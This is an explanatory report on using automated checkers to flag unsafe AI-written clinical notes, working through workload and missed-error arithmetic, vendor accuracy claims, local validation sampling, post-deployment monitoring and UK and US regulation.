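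## Calculate the effect on workload and missed errors

Once a hospital knows how often a checker flags unsafe drafts and how often it flags safe ones, it can estimate how many hours the checker would save and how many errors would still reach the record. Both figures depend on what clinicians do with the drafts that the checker leaves unflagged. There are three main options:

| Use | What clinicians read before sign-off | Work it can remove | What the hospital has to show |
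|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Flagged drafts only | Most sign-off review | No more serious errors reach the record than under full review |
| Warning | Every draft, with flags shown | None directly | Clinicians correct more errors with the flags than without them |
| Auditing | Every draft, without flags | Expert rating of finished notes | Estimated error rates are accurate enough to reveal trends |

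According to the workload argument, software must do some of the checking. Only filtering reduces how much the clinicians who sign the notes have to check. Filtering also needs the strongest evidence, because nobody reads the unsafe drafts that the checker passes.

### Filtering 1,000 drafts

Aali and colleagues designed their checkers to filter drafts for expert review. In their scheme, drafts in the lowest of four risk grades need no review, and review is optional for the next grade. Their best open model, MedVAL-4B, is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. In their tests, it flagged 83.9% of unsafe drafts and left 75.2% of safe ones unflagged.

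Suppose a hospital uses MedVAL-4B to filter 1,000 drafts. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- 50 of the drafts (5%) are unsafe.
- MedVAL-4B does as well as it did in the tests, where many of the errors were planted.
- A clinician takes two minutes to review a draft.
- Clinicians find and correct the problem in half of the unsafe drafts they read.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
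| Flagged | 42 | 236 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 714 | 722 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Reading all 1,000 drafts takes 33 hours, and reading the 278 flagged ones takes about 9. Precision is 15%, so clinicians read five or six false alarms for each unsafe draft.

When clinicians review every draft, they miss 25 of the 50 unsafe ones. With filtering, 8 unsafe drafts enter the record unread and clinicians miss half of the 42 they read, so 29 get through in total. Filtering saves the hospital 24 hours but lets through four more unsafe drafts, or one more for every six hours saved.

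*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this ratio the break-even defect cost. Filtering saves staff time overall only if each extra unsafe draft takes less than six hours to correct. A wrong appointment date might take ten minutes. Staff hours are a poor measure of the harm from an error such as a false aspirin allergy, so a favourable ratio does not show that filtering is safe.

#### When flags help clinicians find the error

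A flag tells the clinician that something may be wrong, and a good one points to the sentence. Clinicians may therefore catch more than half of the unsafe drafts that carry a flag:

| Share of flagged unsafe drafts corrected | Unsafe drafts missed with filtering |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 80% | 16 |

At about 60%, filtering misses no more than full review does. The general condition for matching full review is:

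sensitivity × detection in flagged drafts = detection in ordinary review

The prevalence of unsafe drafts doesn't affect whether clinicians miss more of them with a filter than without one. MedVAL-4B flags 84% of unsafe drafts, so clinicians who catch 80% without the filter would have to catch 95% of the flagged ones to match that rate. Clinicians who catch more than 84% without the filter will always miss more with it, even if they correct every flagged draft. A hospital therefore can't judge a filter without measuring how many unsafe drafts its clinicians catch on their own.

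The condition has to hold for each type of error. The fact-by-fact pipeline described earlier flagged about a quarter of the notes with planted omissions. If a hospital used such a checker to filter 50 drafts with serious omissions, about 37 would go unread and clinicians would miss the omissions in half of the rest. That makes about 44 missed drafts, compared with 25 if clinicians read all 50.

### How prevalence changes the result

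The 5% figure is a guess, and published studies would support higher or lower ones. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* examined ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning and found a high potential for harm in 3.1% of DeepSeek's drafts, 2% of ChatGPT's and 0.8% of the records physicians wrote. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rejected 3.1% of 292 AI-written summaries and only partly trusted another 11.6%. The prevalence of unsafe summaries there could be 3% or 15%, depending on whether partly trusted ones count as unsafe. The strict panel's ratings in the study by Fox and colleagues would imply a prevalence near 30% for visit notes.

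This table repeats the calculation with the other assumptions unchanged:

| | 1% unsafe | 5% unsafe | 30% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged | 254 | 278 | 425 |
| Precision | 3% | 15% | 59% |
| Hours of review with filtering | 8.5 | 9.3 | 14.2 |
| Missed with full review | 5 | 25 | 150 |
| Missed with filtering | 6 | 29 | 174 |
| Time saved per extra missed draft | 31 hours | 6 hours | 48 minutes |

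Filtering adds the fewest missed errors when the drafts are already good, but then almost every flag is a false alarm. When 30% of drafts are unsafe, the flags are much more reliable, but 150 unsafe drafts get through even with full review, so a hospital in that position needs to get a better scribe before adding a checker.

### Comparing checkers

Sensitivity determines how many unsafe drafts go unread, while specificity mainly determines the workload because most drafts are safe. The next table compares MedVAL-4B with two alternatives from the same tests and with a judge from the Mayo Clinic. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested the Mayo Clinic judge on an assistant's answers to surgical patients. The table assumes 5% prevalence and 50% detection by clinicians.

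| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drafts flagged | Precision | Unsafe drafts unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVAL-4B | 83.9% | 75.2% | 278 | 15% | 8 |
| GPT-4o without special training | 83.5% | 86.1% | 174 | 24% | 8 |
| Three small trained models combined | 89.9% | 68.6% | 343 | 13% | 5 |
| Mayo Clinic judge | 90.2% | 94.6% | 96 | 47% | 5 |

GPT-4o would leave as many unsafe drafts unread as MedVAL-4B but flag about 100 fewer drafts in total. A hospital might still prefer the smaller MedVAL-4B because patients' data need not leave the hospital. Combining three small models catches about three more unsafe drafts than MedVAL-4B alone but raises 63 more false alarms.

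The Mayo Clinic judge looks best, but it assessed short answers with access to approved guidance, so its figures may not carry over to visit notes. Collaco and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive result, so their published "specificity" of 90.2% is the share of incorrect answers the judge caught. In their data, physicians considered 28% of the answers incorrect, and 87% of the judge's flags were right. If only 5% of answers were incorrect, fewer than half of the same judge's flags would be right.

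Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report far higher precision at low prevalence in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. They tested a Qwen3 model on 95,582 human-written radiology reports, 4.6% of which contained errors. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99, and precision was 0.90. The errors could be detected from the report alone, such as a fracture that is on the left in one place and on the right in another, so the model didn't have to compare the report with a separate source.

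Even that result may not hold elsewhere. At a second hospital, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.94. If both were 0.94 and prevalence were again 4.6%, precision would be 43%. Another study's title, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, states the opposite conclusion about two older models that checked radiology reports without being shown examples.

### What a filter would have to prove

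Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an example of a strict entry test in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, although their system makes diagnoses rather than checking notes. The system accepts the half of its diagnoses with the best supporting evidence, but only if a calibration set shows with 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are correct. If a single run fails this test, the hospital can try the consensus of five runs. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

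On 551 acute-care cases, 98.9% of the diagnoses the system accepted were correct, compared with 84% of all the model's diagnoses. The system sent clinicians every case from several harder collections, including one covering other specialties and one with imaging results removed. Rerunning the model did not help with these cases, because it could repeat the same wrong diagnosis.

A hospital could copy the procedure, but the 95% target would be useless for drafts. If 95% of drafts are already safe, a checker that approves everything comes close to meeting it. The hospital would instead need to limit the percentage of unflagged drafts that are unsafe, and set that limit well below the percentage of all drafts that are unsafe. In the MedVAL-4B example, 5% of all drafts are unsafe, compared with 1.1% of unflagged drafts.

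Reviewers must read many drafts to show that the error rate is low. Lijo's rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the chosen limit on the error rate and check that many items. If none has an error, the rate is below the limit with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, reviewers would have to read 300 unflagged drafts and find nothing unsafe. MedVAL-4B would nearly always fail this test at 5% prevalence. The reviewers would also need the source and more time than clinicians have at sign-off.

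### Why the misses of clinician and checker do not multiply

Warnings seem safer than filtering because the clinician still reads every draft. If the clinician misses 50% of unsafe drafts and the checker misses 16%, multiplying the two rates suggests that both would miss only 8%, or 4 of the 50.

That holds only if the two make unrelated mistakes. The true number could be anything from none to all 8 of the drafts the checker missed, depending on how much their misses overlap.

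The study of CARE by Bedi and colleagues gives some idea of how much CARE's misses overlap with clinicians' misses. CARE's flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians who could see the flags highlighted 60.3%. If the misses were unrelated, about 17% of omissions would have escaped both, but 21% did. The excess is small, but it is not a clean measure of the overlap because the clinicians could see the flags.

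Multiplying also assumes that clinicians correct every error the checker flags. In the CARE study, GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries. By its labels, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not clinicians had seen flags. The flags drew clinicians' attention to more omissions but did not measurably improve the final text. Clinicians also edited fabricated sentences at similar rates whether CARE had flagged them (51%) or not (58%).

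The same problem appears in prescribing. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists working with a language model did better on simulated cases than either did alone. Together they still missed 39% of the errors, and 43% of the problems they reported were false alarms.

#### Warnings and time

Flags rarely save time by themselves. Reviews in the CARE study took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without. If resolving a flag adds 30 seconds to each flagged draft in the MedVAL-4B example, total review time rises from 33 hours to about 36.

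On long documents, reviewing the flags can become a second reading task. To keep the average share of unflagged omissions below 15%, CARE highlighted 29% of the sentences in a recorded consultation but 66% of those in the source notes for a discharge summary, an average of 236 sentences.

Even good drafts take time to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI-written reports on 24 cases about as highly as their own, but noticed no significant time saving because they still had to verify everything. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox".

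### What clinicians do with flags

Few published studies have tested a checker of AI-generated drafts in live documentation work and measured time or errors. The CARE study comes close, but its three clinicians were all co-authors and worked on benchmark documents. The Mayo Clinic judge assessed real patients' conversations, but only afterwards, so it could not affect their care.

The best evidence from live use comes from AI Consult, a related tool in Kenya. It reads the notes clinicians write during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes in their notes or decisions, with red alerts for the most serious. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

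Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes than those without it, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the difference favoured the tool but was not significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Better documentation is therefore weak evidence of better patient outcomes.

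An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| Clinician's response to the advice | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. It judged just 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate, so bad advice can't explain most of the remaining cases. Counting every correct flag as a corrected error therefore greatly overestimates how many errors are corrected.

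How a hospital introduces a tool can change how clinicians respond to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an earlier study of AI Consult in which the rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20% after the clinics' operator made the tool more reliable and began actively supporting its use. The rate stayed at 40% in the comparison group. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, clinicians who saw a model's advice left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, made minor changes in 24% and made major changes in 13%. An unchanged note may mean that the clinician ignored the advice or that it contained nothing useful.

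#### False alarms and attention

A clinician with 20 drafts a day would see five or six flags from MedVAL-4B, and on average fewer than one of them would be correct. At 1% prevalence, the clinician would see about five flags a day and one correct flag every six days. Clinicians who learn that flags are usually wrong will start to dismiss them quickly, including the correct ones. Qiu and colleagues cite this *alert fatigue*, already known from older hospital software, as a reason not to make clinicians verify every case.

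Raising the threshold for a flag would help by reducing the number of flags, but it would also let more unsafe drafts through. Quoting the relevant line of the transcript in each flag may work better, because the clinician can then dismiss a false alarm in seconds without guessing.

#### Less care with unflagged drafts

In the example, an unflagged draft has a 1.1% chance of being unsafe, down from 5% before the check. This gives a busy clinician some reason to read it less carefully, but there is a danger that they may relax more than the checker's accuracy justifies.

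Lijo tested how false reassurance affects a language model reviewing AI-written business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This result concerns software, but people with limited time must also choose how much to check.

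The CARE study found no clear sign that flags made clinicians more likely to miss unflagged omissions. Clinicians who saw CARE's flags found roughly half of the omissions it had not flagged, about the same as clinicians working without flags. But they had instructions to search for omissions, and each reviewed only 25 documents, so they had little time to come to trust the flags.

The net effect on missed errors depends on whether flags help clinicians correct unsafe drafts. Suppose clinicians correct 70% of flagged unsafe drafts and 50% of unflagged ones. They then miss 17 of the 50 unsafe drafts, compared with 25 without a checker. If they read unflagged drafts less carefully and correct only 20% of the unsafe ones, they miss 19, which is still fewer than 25. But if the flags also don't help, so that clinicians correct only 50% of flagged unsafe drafts and still 20% of unflagged ones, they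 miss 27, two more than without the checker.

### Auditing saves expert time

Automated checking saves time most clearly in auditing, where it replaces a slow task that few people can do. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) describes an English hospital where clinicians had rated about 47 human-written discharge summaries a month. Each rating took 8 minutes and 35 seconds, for a total of almost seven hours a month. A trained model rated 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes.

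The comparison somewhat favors the model, since clinicians assessed 38 items per summary and the model assessed three sections. The larger sample was still valuable. If 70% of summaries meet a standard, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with a sample of 47 and about 3 with a sample of 1,000. An apparent drop in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared with 1,000 summaries a month.

Hudson and colleagues argue that an audit can tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable in a tool that writes clinical text. This is true if the mistakes are stable, because a hospital can correct for them:

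estimated prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the MedVAL-4B example, the checker flags 27.8% of drafts, but the true error rate is 5%, which is what the formula gives. Reporting the flag rate as the error rate would overstate it by more than five times.

The correction is sensitive to small changes in the checker. If specificity fell from 75.2% to 73.2% without anyone noticing, the estimate would rise from 5% to more than 8% even though the drafts had not changed. Clinicians therefore still need to rate a small random sample, but that takes far less time than rating everything.

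### The case for filtering

Having clinicians review every draft is a weak safeguard if they miss half of the unsafe ones. Spreading their attention evenly over 1,000 drafts also wastes most of it. Filtering lets a hospital use part of the time it saves to check the drafts most likely to be dangerous more closely.

Lijo models checking as a search in which the remaining chance of missing an error shrinks steadily with time. If two minutes of reading catches half of the unsafe drafts, four minutes catches 75%. The results for MedVAL-4B would be:

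| Review policy | Hours | Unsafe drafts missed |
|---|---|---|
| All drafts, 2 minutes each | 33 | 25 |
| Flagged drafts, 2 minutes each | 9 | 29 |
| Flagged drafts, 4 minutes each | 19 | 19 |
| Flagged drafts, 7 minutes each | 32 | 12 |

If clinicians spent four minutes on each flagged draft, they would save 15 hours, and the number of drafts with missed errors would fall by about a quarter. A more sensitive checker would do better still. On these figures, directing clinicians to the riskiest drafts protects patients better than requiring them to read every draft.

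The search model is weak because extra review time doesn't always help clinicians find errors. It helps if the clinician overlooked a wrong dose that is obvious from the transcript, but does little if the clinician trusts the draft or if the evidence is in a recording that nobody plays back. A hospital can test whether extra time helps by timing clinicians as they review flagged drafts with known errors.

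### The case for reading every draft

The benefits of filtering depend on figures that hospitals should not take from a published test, and Aali and colleagues call for prospective studies. The assumption that clinicians catch only half of unsafe drafts may also be too pessimistic for a GP who reads the note while the patient is still in the room. If that GP catches 90%, MedVAL-4B could not match full review, no matter how well its flags worked.

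An unread error can also persist after the visit. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) had language models summarise records into which researchers had inserted tentative diagnoses. A clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and found that 10 of the insertions had carried through. The inserted text was synthetic, but the result shows how one unread sentence could reach readers who never see the original note.

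Legal and professional responsibility also limits how hospitals can use a checker. Under NHS England's guidance, clinicians approve every output, so a hospital that follows it can use a checker for warnings or audits, but not to decide which notes a clinician may skip. Similar expectations exist elsewhere. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* describes senior radiologists' review of residents' draft reports as "legally mandated", and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management* concludes that hospitals should not use AI-written summaries unless clinicians verify them and accountability for the final document is clear.

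A filter may also face closer regulation than a tool that drafts notes for review, because its mistakes can affect care without a clinician reviewing them first. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* advises developers to consider asking regulators early whether a judge that influences clinical decisions counts as a medical device.

Clinicians who will be held responsible for any errors have good reason to refuse to sign notes they have not read. A hospital that wanted to use filtering would first have to decide who is responsible for the unread notes. It should also label those notes in the record, because the next doctor will otherwise assume from the signature that a colleague has checked the allergies and doses.

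## Validate locally, monitor and hold vendors to their claims

A hospital relies on the vendor's figures until it has done its own tests of a checker. Those figures are often true in a narrow sense, so the hospital has to find out what they measure.

### Reading an accuracy figure

TORTUS, whose staff ran the study of 12,999 note sentences, sells an AI scribe with a built-in checker called the Shell. According to TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell*, the system automatically removes 93% of detected hallucinations and has raised the share of hallucination-free notes from 34% to 86% in live use.

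The 93% applies only to fabrications the detector finds. If a batch of notes contains 100 fabrications and the detector finds 60, removing 93% of those eliminates 56 and leaves 44 in the notes. If the same detector also determines which notes are hallucination-free, the 86% counted as such includes notes whose fabrications it missed. Clinicians would have to read a sample of corrected notes to estimate how many notes this affects.

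TORTUS advertises on its product page, *The Shell*, that its system verifies every statement in every note, but checking statements wouldn't reveal omissions. The company also promises not to store patient audio. This is good for privacy, but an auditor can't listen for a misheard drug name unless the hospital records some visits itself, with the patients' agreement.

A buyer can put the same questions to any vendor:

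| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What was the task? | A result for discharge summaries may not hold for visit notes. |
| What was the unit? | An error in 1.5% of sentences can mean an error in a third of notes. |
| Who set the reference standard, and under what rules? | A more lenient reviewer can multiply the number of errors upheld. |
| How many unsafe drafts were in the test? | "95% sensitivity" may mean 19 out of 20. |
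| What is the confidence interval? | For 19 out of 20, it runs from about 75% to almost 100%. |
| Which versions of the scribe and checker? | The vendor may have replaced either one since the test. |
| Who ran the test and chose the drafts? | A vendor can leave out noisy recordings or report only its best set-up. |

### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over this and similar claims. The press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), calls the figures "likely inaccurate" and says they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient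 data in real time.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that for five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its software's output, it must either disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about the data or models behind its products, the products' known limitations, and misuses that make errors more likely. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that customers must receive whatever they reasonably need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy", and suggests that buyers ask other vendors questions based on these terms.

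Pieces paid no penalty. It denied any wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate in a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). It also argued that the agreement covered only how it reported that rate, not the safety of its products, and that the industry had no common way to grade hallucinations in inpatient summaries.

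The last point is fair. The press release gives no corrected rate, and nobody outside the company could easily have calculated one without an agreed definition of "severe". But the lack of an agreed definition is a good reason to publish the one used, next to the number.

The number was also very hard to prove. Lijo's rule divides 3 by the limit to get the sample size, so reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show a rate below 1 per 100,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 clinicians working full time for a year.

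Pieces Technologies had earlier announced, on reaching its millionth summary, that it was on track for less than one severe error per million. Even if experts had read all million summaries and found no severe errors, they could only have ruled out rates above 3 per million. A figure this small almost certainly comes from errors that users reported or software detected, and both methods miss some.

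The agreement should run until September 2029, although Pieces said the attorney general could end it early on request. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. A hospital considering the successor product should ask whether the new owner still makes these disclosures.

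### How many drafts a local test needs

The same arithmetic applies when a hospital tests a checker on a smaller scale. If the checker misses 1% of unsafe drafts, its chance of catching all *n* unsafe drafts in a test is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 300. So if the checker catches all 300, the hospital can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 1% of unsafe drafts.

The difficulty is finding 300 unsafe drafts. If 5% of drafts are unsafe, clinicians have to read about 6,000.

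| Miss rate to rule out | Unsafe drafts needed, with no misses | Drafts to read at 5% prevalence | Hours at 10 minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 600 | 100 |
| 5% | 60 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

These hours cover one reader per draft. Adding a second independent reader doubles the hours. At 1% prevalence, every figure in the last two columns is five times as large.

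The table also assumes that the checker misses no unsafe drafts. If it misses one, the hospital needs about 470 unsafe drafts to rule out a 1% miss rate, and if it misses two, about 630. The hospital has to fix the sample size in advance, because a tester who keeps adding drafts until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

Current checkers would quickly fail the 1% test. MedVAL-4B missed 16% of unsafe drafts in its own developers' study, and the Mayo Clinic judge missed 10% of incorrect answers. A hospital that plans to use a checker only for warnings could accept similar miss rates and run a much smaller test. The thousand-hour test is for vendors who claim that clinicians can safely stop reading unflagged drafts.

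#### Why unflagged drafts need sampling

If reviewers saved time by reading only the flagged drafts, where most of the errors are, the checker's sensitivity would appear to be 100%, because it has flagged every unsafe draft in that group.

The hospital can instead take a random sample from each group and scale up the results. Suppose MedVAL-4B checks 6,000 drafts, flags 1,665 and leaves 4,335 unflagged:

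| | Drafts | Clinicians read | Unsafe in sample | Estimated unsafe in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,665 | 300 | 45 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 4,335 | 600 | 7 | 51 |

The estimated sensitivity is 250 ÷ 301, or 83%. Reading 900 drafts takes 150 hours instead of 1,000.

Reading only a sample of drafts makes the estimate of sensitivity less precise. The estimate of missed drafts rests on seven unsafe drafts, and that number could easily have been three or fourteen by chance. Sensitivity could therefore be from about 71% to 93%, and the range widens slightly once the uncertainty in the flagged sample is included. Reading all 6,000 drafts would narrow it to about 80% to 88%. If the hospital has time to read more drafts, most of them should be unflagged.

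#### Sampling by risk

Some drafts are more likely to be unsafe, such as those from noisy rooms, consultations with an interpreter, or visits by patients who take many medicines. Suppose these make up a fifth of all drafts, and 17% of them are unsafe compared with 2% of the rest. Overall prevalence is still 5%, but clinicians can find 300 unsafe drafts by reading about 1,800 high-risk ones.

A perfect result on those 300 would apply only to high-risk drafts. In this example, about a third of all unsafe drafts are among the ordinary ones. If the checker missed 1% of unsafe high-risk drafts but 10% of unsafe ordinary ones, its overall miss rate would be about 4%. The hospital also needs a smaller random sample of ordinary drafts, and has to weight the two results by each group's share of all unsafe drafts.

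A second checker, built on another company's model, can also help select drafts to read, since drafts that it flags and the first checker passes are a good place to look for misses. Testing with planted errors also saves time, but checkers behave differently on natural errors, so this test can't replace the random sample.

### Monitoring after the checker goes live

A validation result describes one version of the scribe and one version of the checker, and vendors update both. In a joint letter in July 2026, NHS England and the UK medicines regulator told NHS boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the vendor updates the AI model. In its guidance on scribes, NHS England also tells organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

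Neither document gives sample sizes or thresholds. A hospital that uses a checker like MedVAL-4B as a filter could start with these:

| When | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Every week | Compare the share of drafts flagged with its usual level, for each clinic. |
| Every month | Have clinicians read 100 random unflagged drafts and 30 flagged ones against the source. |
| The checker changes | Rerun it on the stored, labelled test set before the new version goes live. |
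| The scribe changes | Label a fresh set of drafts and repeat the local test. |
| 3 of the 100 unflagged drafts are unsafe | Read 200 more within a week. |
| 5 are unsafe, or a missed error seriously harms a patient | Stop filtering and have clinicians read every draft until someone finds the cause. |

Changes to the scribe take much more work to test than changes to the checker. The labels in the stored test set remain correct when the checker changes, so a retest takes little more than computer time. A new scribe makes different mistakes, and clinicians have to read its drafts to find them.

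The monthly audit can take months to detect a rise in unsafe drafts. In the earlier example, 1.1% of unflagged drafts were unsafe, so a sample of 100 should contain about one. A trigger of five would cause a false alarm in only about one normal month in 200, but if the true rate tripled, it would detect the change in only about one month in four. The lower trigger of three would detect the tripling in about two months out of three, but would cause a false alarm in one normal month in ten.

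The weekly flag rate takes no expert time to track and shows changes sooner. If a hospital produces 1,000 drafts a week and the share flagged drops from 28% to 20%, chance is not a plausible explanation. Either the drafts have improved or the software has changed, and the vendor should be able to say which.

Auditing uses up some of the time that filtering saves. Reading the 100 unflagged drafts takes about 17 hours, and filtering saved 24 hours per 1,000 drafts in the earlier calculation. A monthly audit would therefore use about 70% of the time saved at a clinic that produces 1,000 drafts a month, but only about 7% at a hospital that produces 10,000. Small clinics may need to pool their audits, which works only if they use the same products in similar ways.

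A hospital that stops filtering drafts also needs clinicians with time to go back to reading every one. If it has already filled the saved hours with extra appointments, managers will be reluctant to suspend the checker even when the audit shows that they should.

#### Reports from clinicians and patients

Clinicians should be able to report an error from the screen where they read the draft. The report should save the source, the draft, any flags and the version numbers, so someone can search other notes for the same mistake. NHS England directs safety concerns to local incident systems, which feed a national service for learning from such events. Concerns about products that count as medical devices also go to the regulator through its Yellow Card scheme.

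Patients find errors too. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), several patients described errors that a health professional had overlooked. One, who worked in healthcare, spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary and later heard it described as a typo.

Stanciuc gives more examples from the watchdog's warning, and they would test a checker in different ways:

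- **A reversed result.** A scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", so the patient appeared to have nerve damage. A checker would need the original test result, because the transcript may contain the same mistake.
- **A similar drug name.** A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another. The prescription would expose the error even if the transcript did not.
- **A missing instruction.** A summary left out a consultant's advice to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Omissions like this are the errors that checkers find hardest.
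- **An invented instruction.** A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Most checkers should catch this.

Healthwatch collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, so the stories can't show how common errors are. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes. One patient reported that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

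Its YouGov poll of 4,039 adults is better evidence of public opinion. Of those polled, 38% supported the NHS rollout and 37% opposed it, but 69% would feel more comfortable if the professional committed to checking the scribe's output. A hospital that filters drafts would withdraw that reassurance for most notes.

Patients can report errors only if they know that software wrote the note. Nearly 90% of 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year were not aware of an AI scribe being used, though many of their appointments may not have involved one. Healthwatch wants services to tell patients about scribes when they book and to name someone to contact about errors in the record.

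### Which rules cover a checker

#### The UK medicines regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which software counts as a medical device in Great Britain. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) bases this decision on the product's intended purpose, which depends on the manufacturer's instructions, labelling and advertising. A scribe that only drafts text for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but one that suggests diagnoses is.

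The guidance is about scribes, but some of its examples apply to checkers. Software that organises information from a consultation and presents "checks for potentially missing data" for the clinician to accept or reject is not a device. A checker that flags a patient's penicillin allergy as missing from the note seems to fit this description.

A checker that points out that the GP never asked about allergies is closer to being a medical device. NHS England wants vendors to have safeguards against users getting a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe is not a registered device.

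A checker that only decides which notes a clinician can skip is harder to classify. Like such a checker, one of the MHRA's examples of a medical device saves text to the record without a clinician's review, but it also orders tests by itself. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the checker is a device, and a vendor selling one should ask the MHRA before launch.

A manufacturer's claims can make a product a medical device. A plain summarising tool becomes one if the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", even if a disclaimer elsewhere says otherwise. Claiming that a device performs as a clinician in diagnostic tasks can put it in Class IIa, which requires certification by an independent body. Checking a note against a transcript is not diagnosis, but a vendor who advertises "clinician-level" performance should say which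 task it means.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them. This may already be happening. *TORTUS achieves UKCA Class IIa certification*, by X-on, which works with TORTUS, describes a certified product that writes notes, letters and codes for clinicians to review and does not diagnose. Under the new guidance, a rival with the same purpose would need no certificate. The certification also contradicts Stanciuc's report that none of the scribes in use is regulated as a device.

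#### NHS England

NHS safety standards apply to digital products whether or not they are medical devices, so they should cover a separate checker as well as a scribe. The supplier has to show that its product is safe (DCB0129), and the hospital has to prepare its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan (DCB0160).

The list of approved suppliers offers limited protection because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete. A buyer should still run its own test. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the auditor general of Ontario, Canada, found incorrect, incomplete and invented information in the output of scribes that the provincial government had recommended. The evidence came from only two simulated consultations, so it shows that errors occur but not how often.

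#### The US Food and Drug Administration

The US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of that exemption on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains that, under the new interpretation, software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows enough of its reasoning for a clinician to evaluate. The FDA still oversees software that substitutes for clinical judgment or influences urgent care, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026).

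This guidance covers software that advises clinicians, so applying it to scribes and checkers requires some inference. A checker that quotes the relevant line of the transcript and leaves the decision to the clinician looks low-risk by these criteria. It is much harder to argue that a filter only supports clinicians if it removes their review.

| Rule | Drafting tool | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA device rules | Exempt if it only drafts for a clinician's review | Probably exempt if it only shows flags, unclear if it filters |
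| NHS England's scribe guidance and supplier list | Covered | Covered only as part of a scribe |
| NHS digital safety standards | Covered | Covered |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Relevant if it gives clinical advice | Probably exempt if the clinician can review its reasoning, doubtful if it filters |
| Texas law on deceptive trade | Covers advertising claims | Covers advertising claims |

UK rules may tighten. In September 2026 a national commission on AI in healthcare recommended staged rollouts, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). These are recommendations to the government, so for now hospitals have to write such protections into their own contracts.
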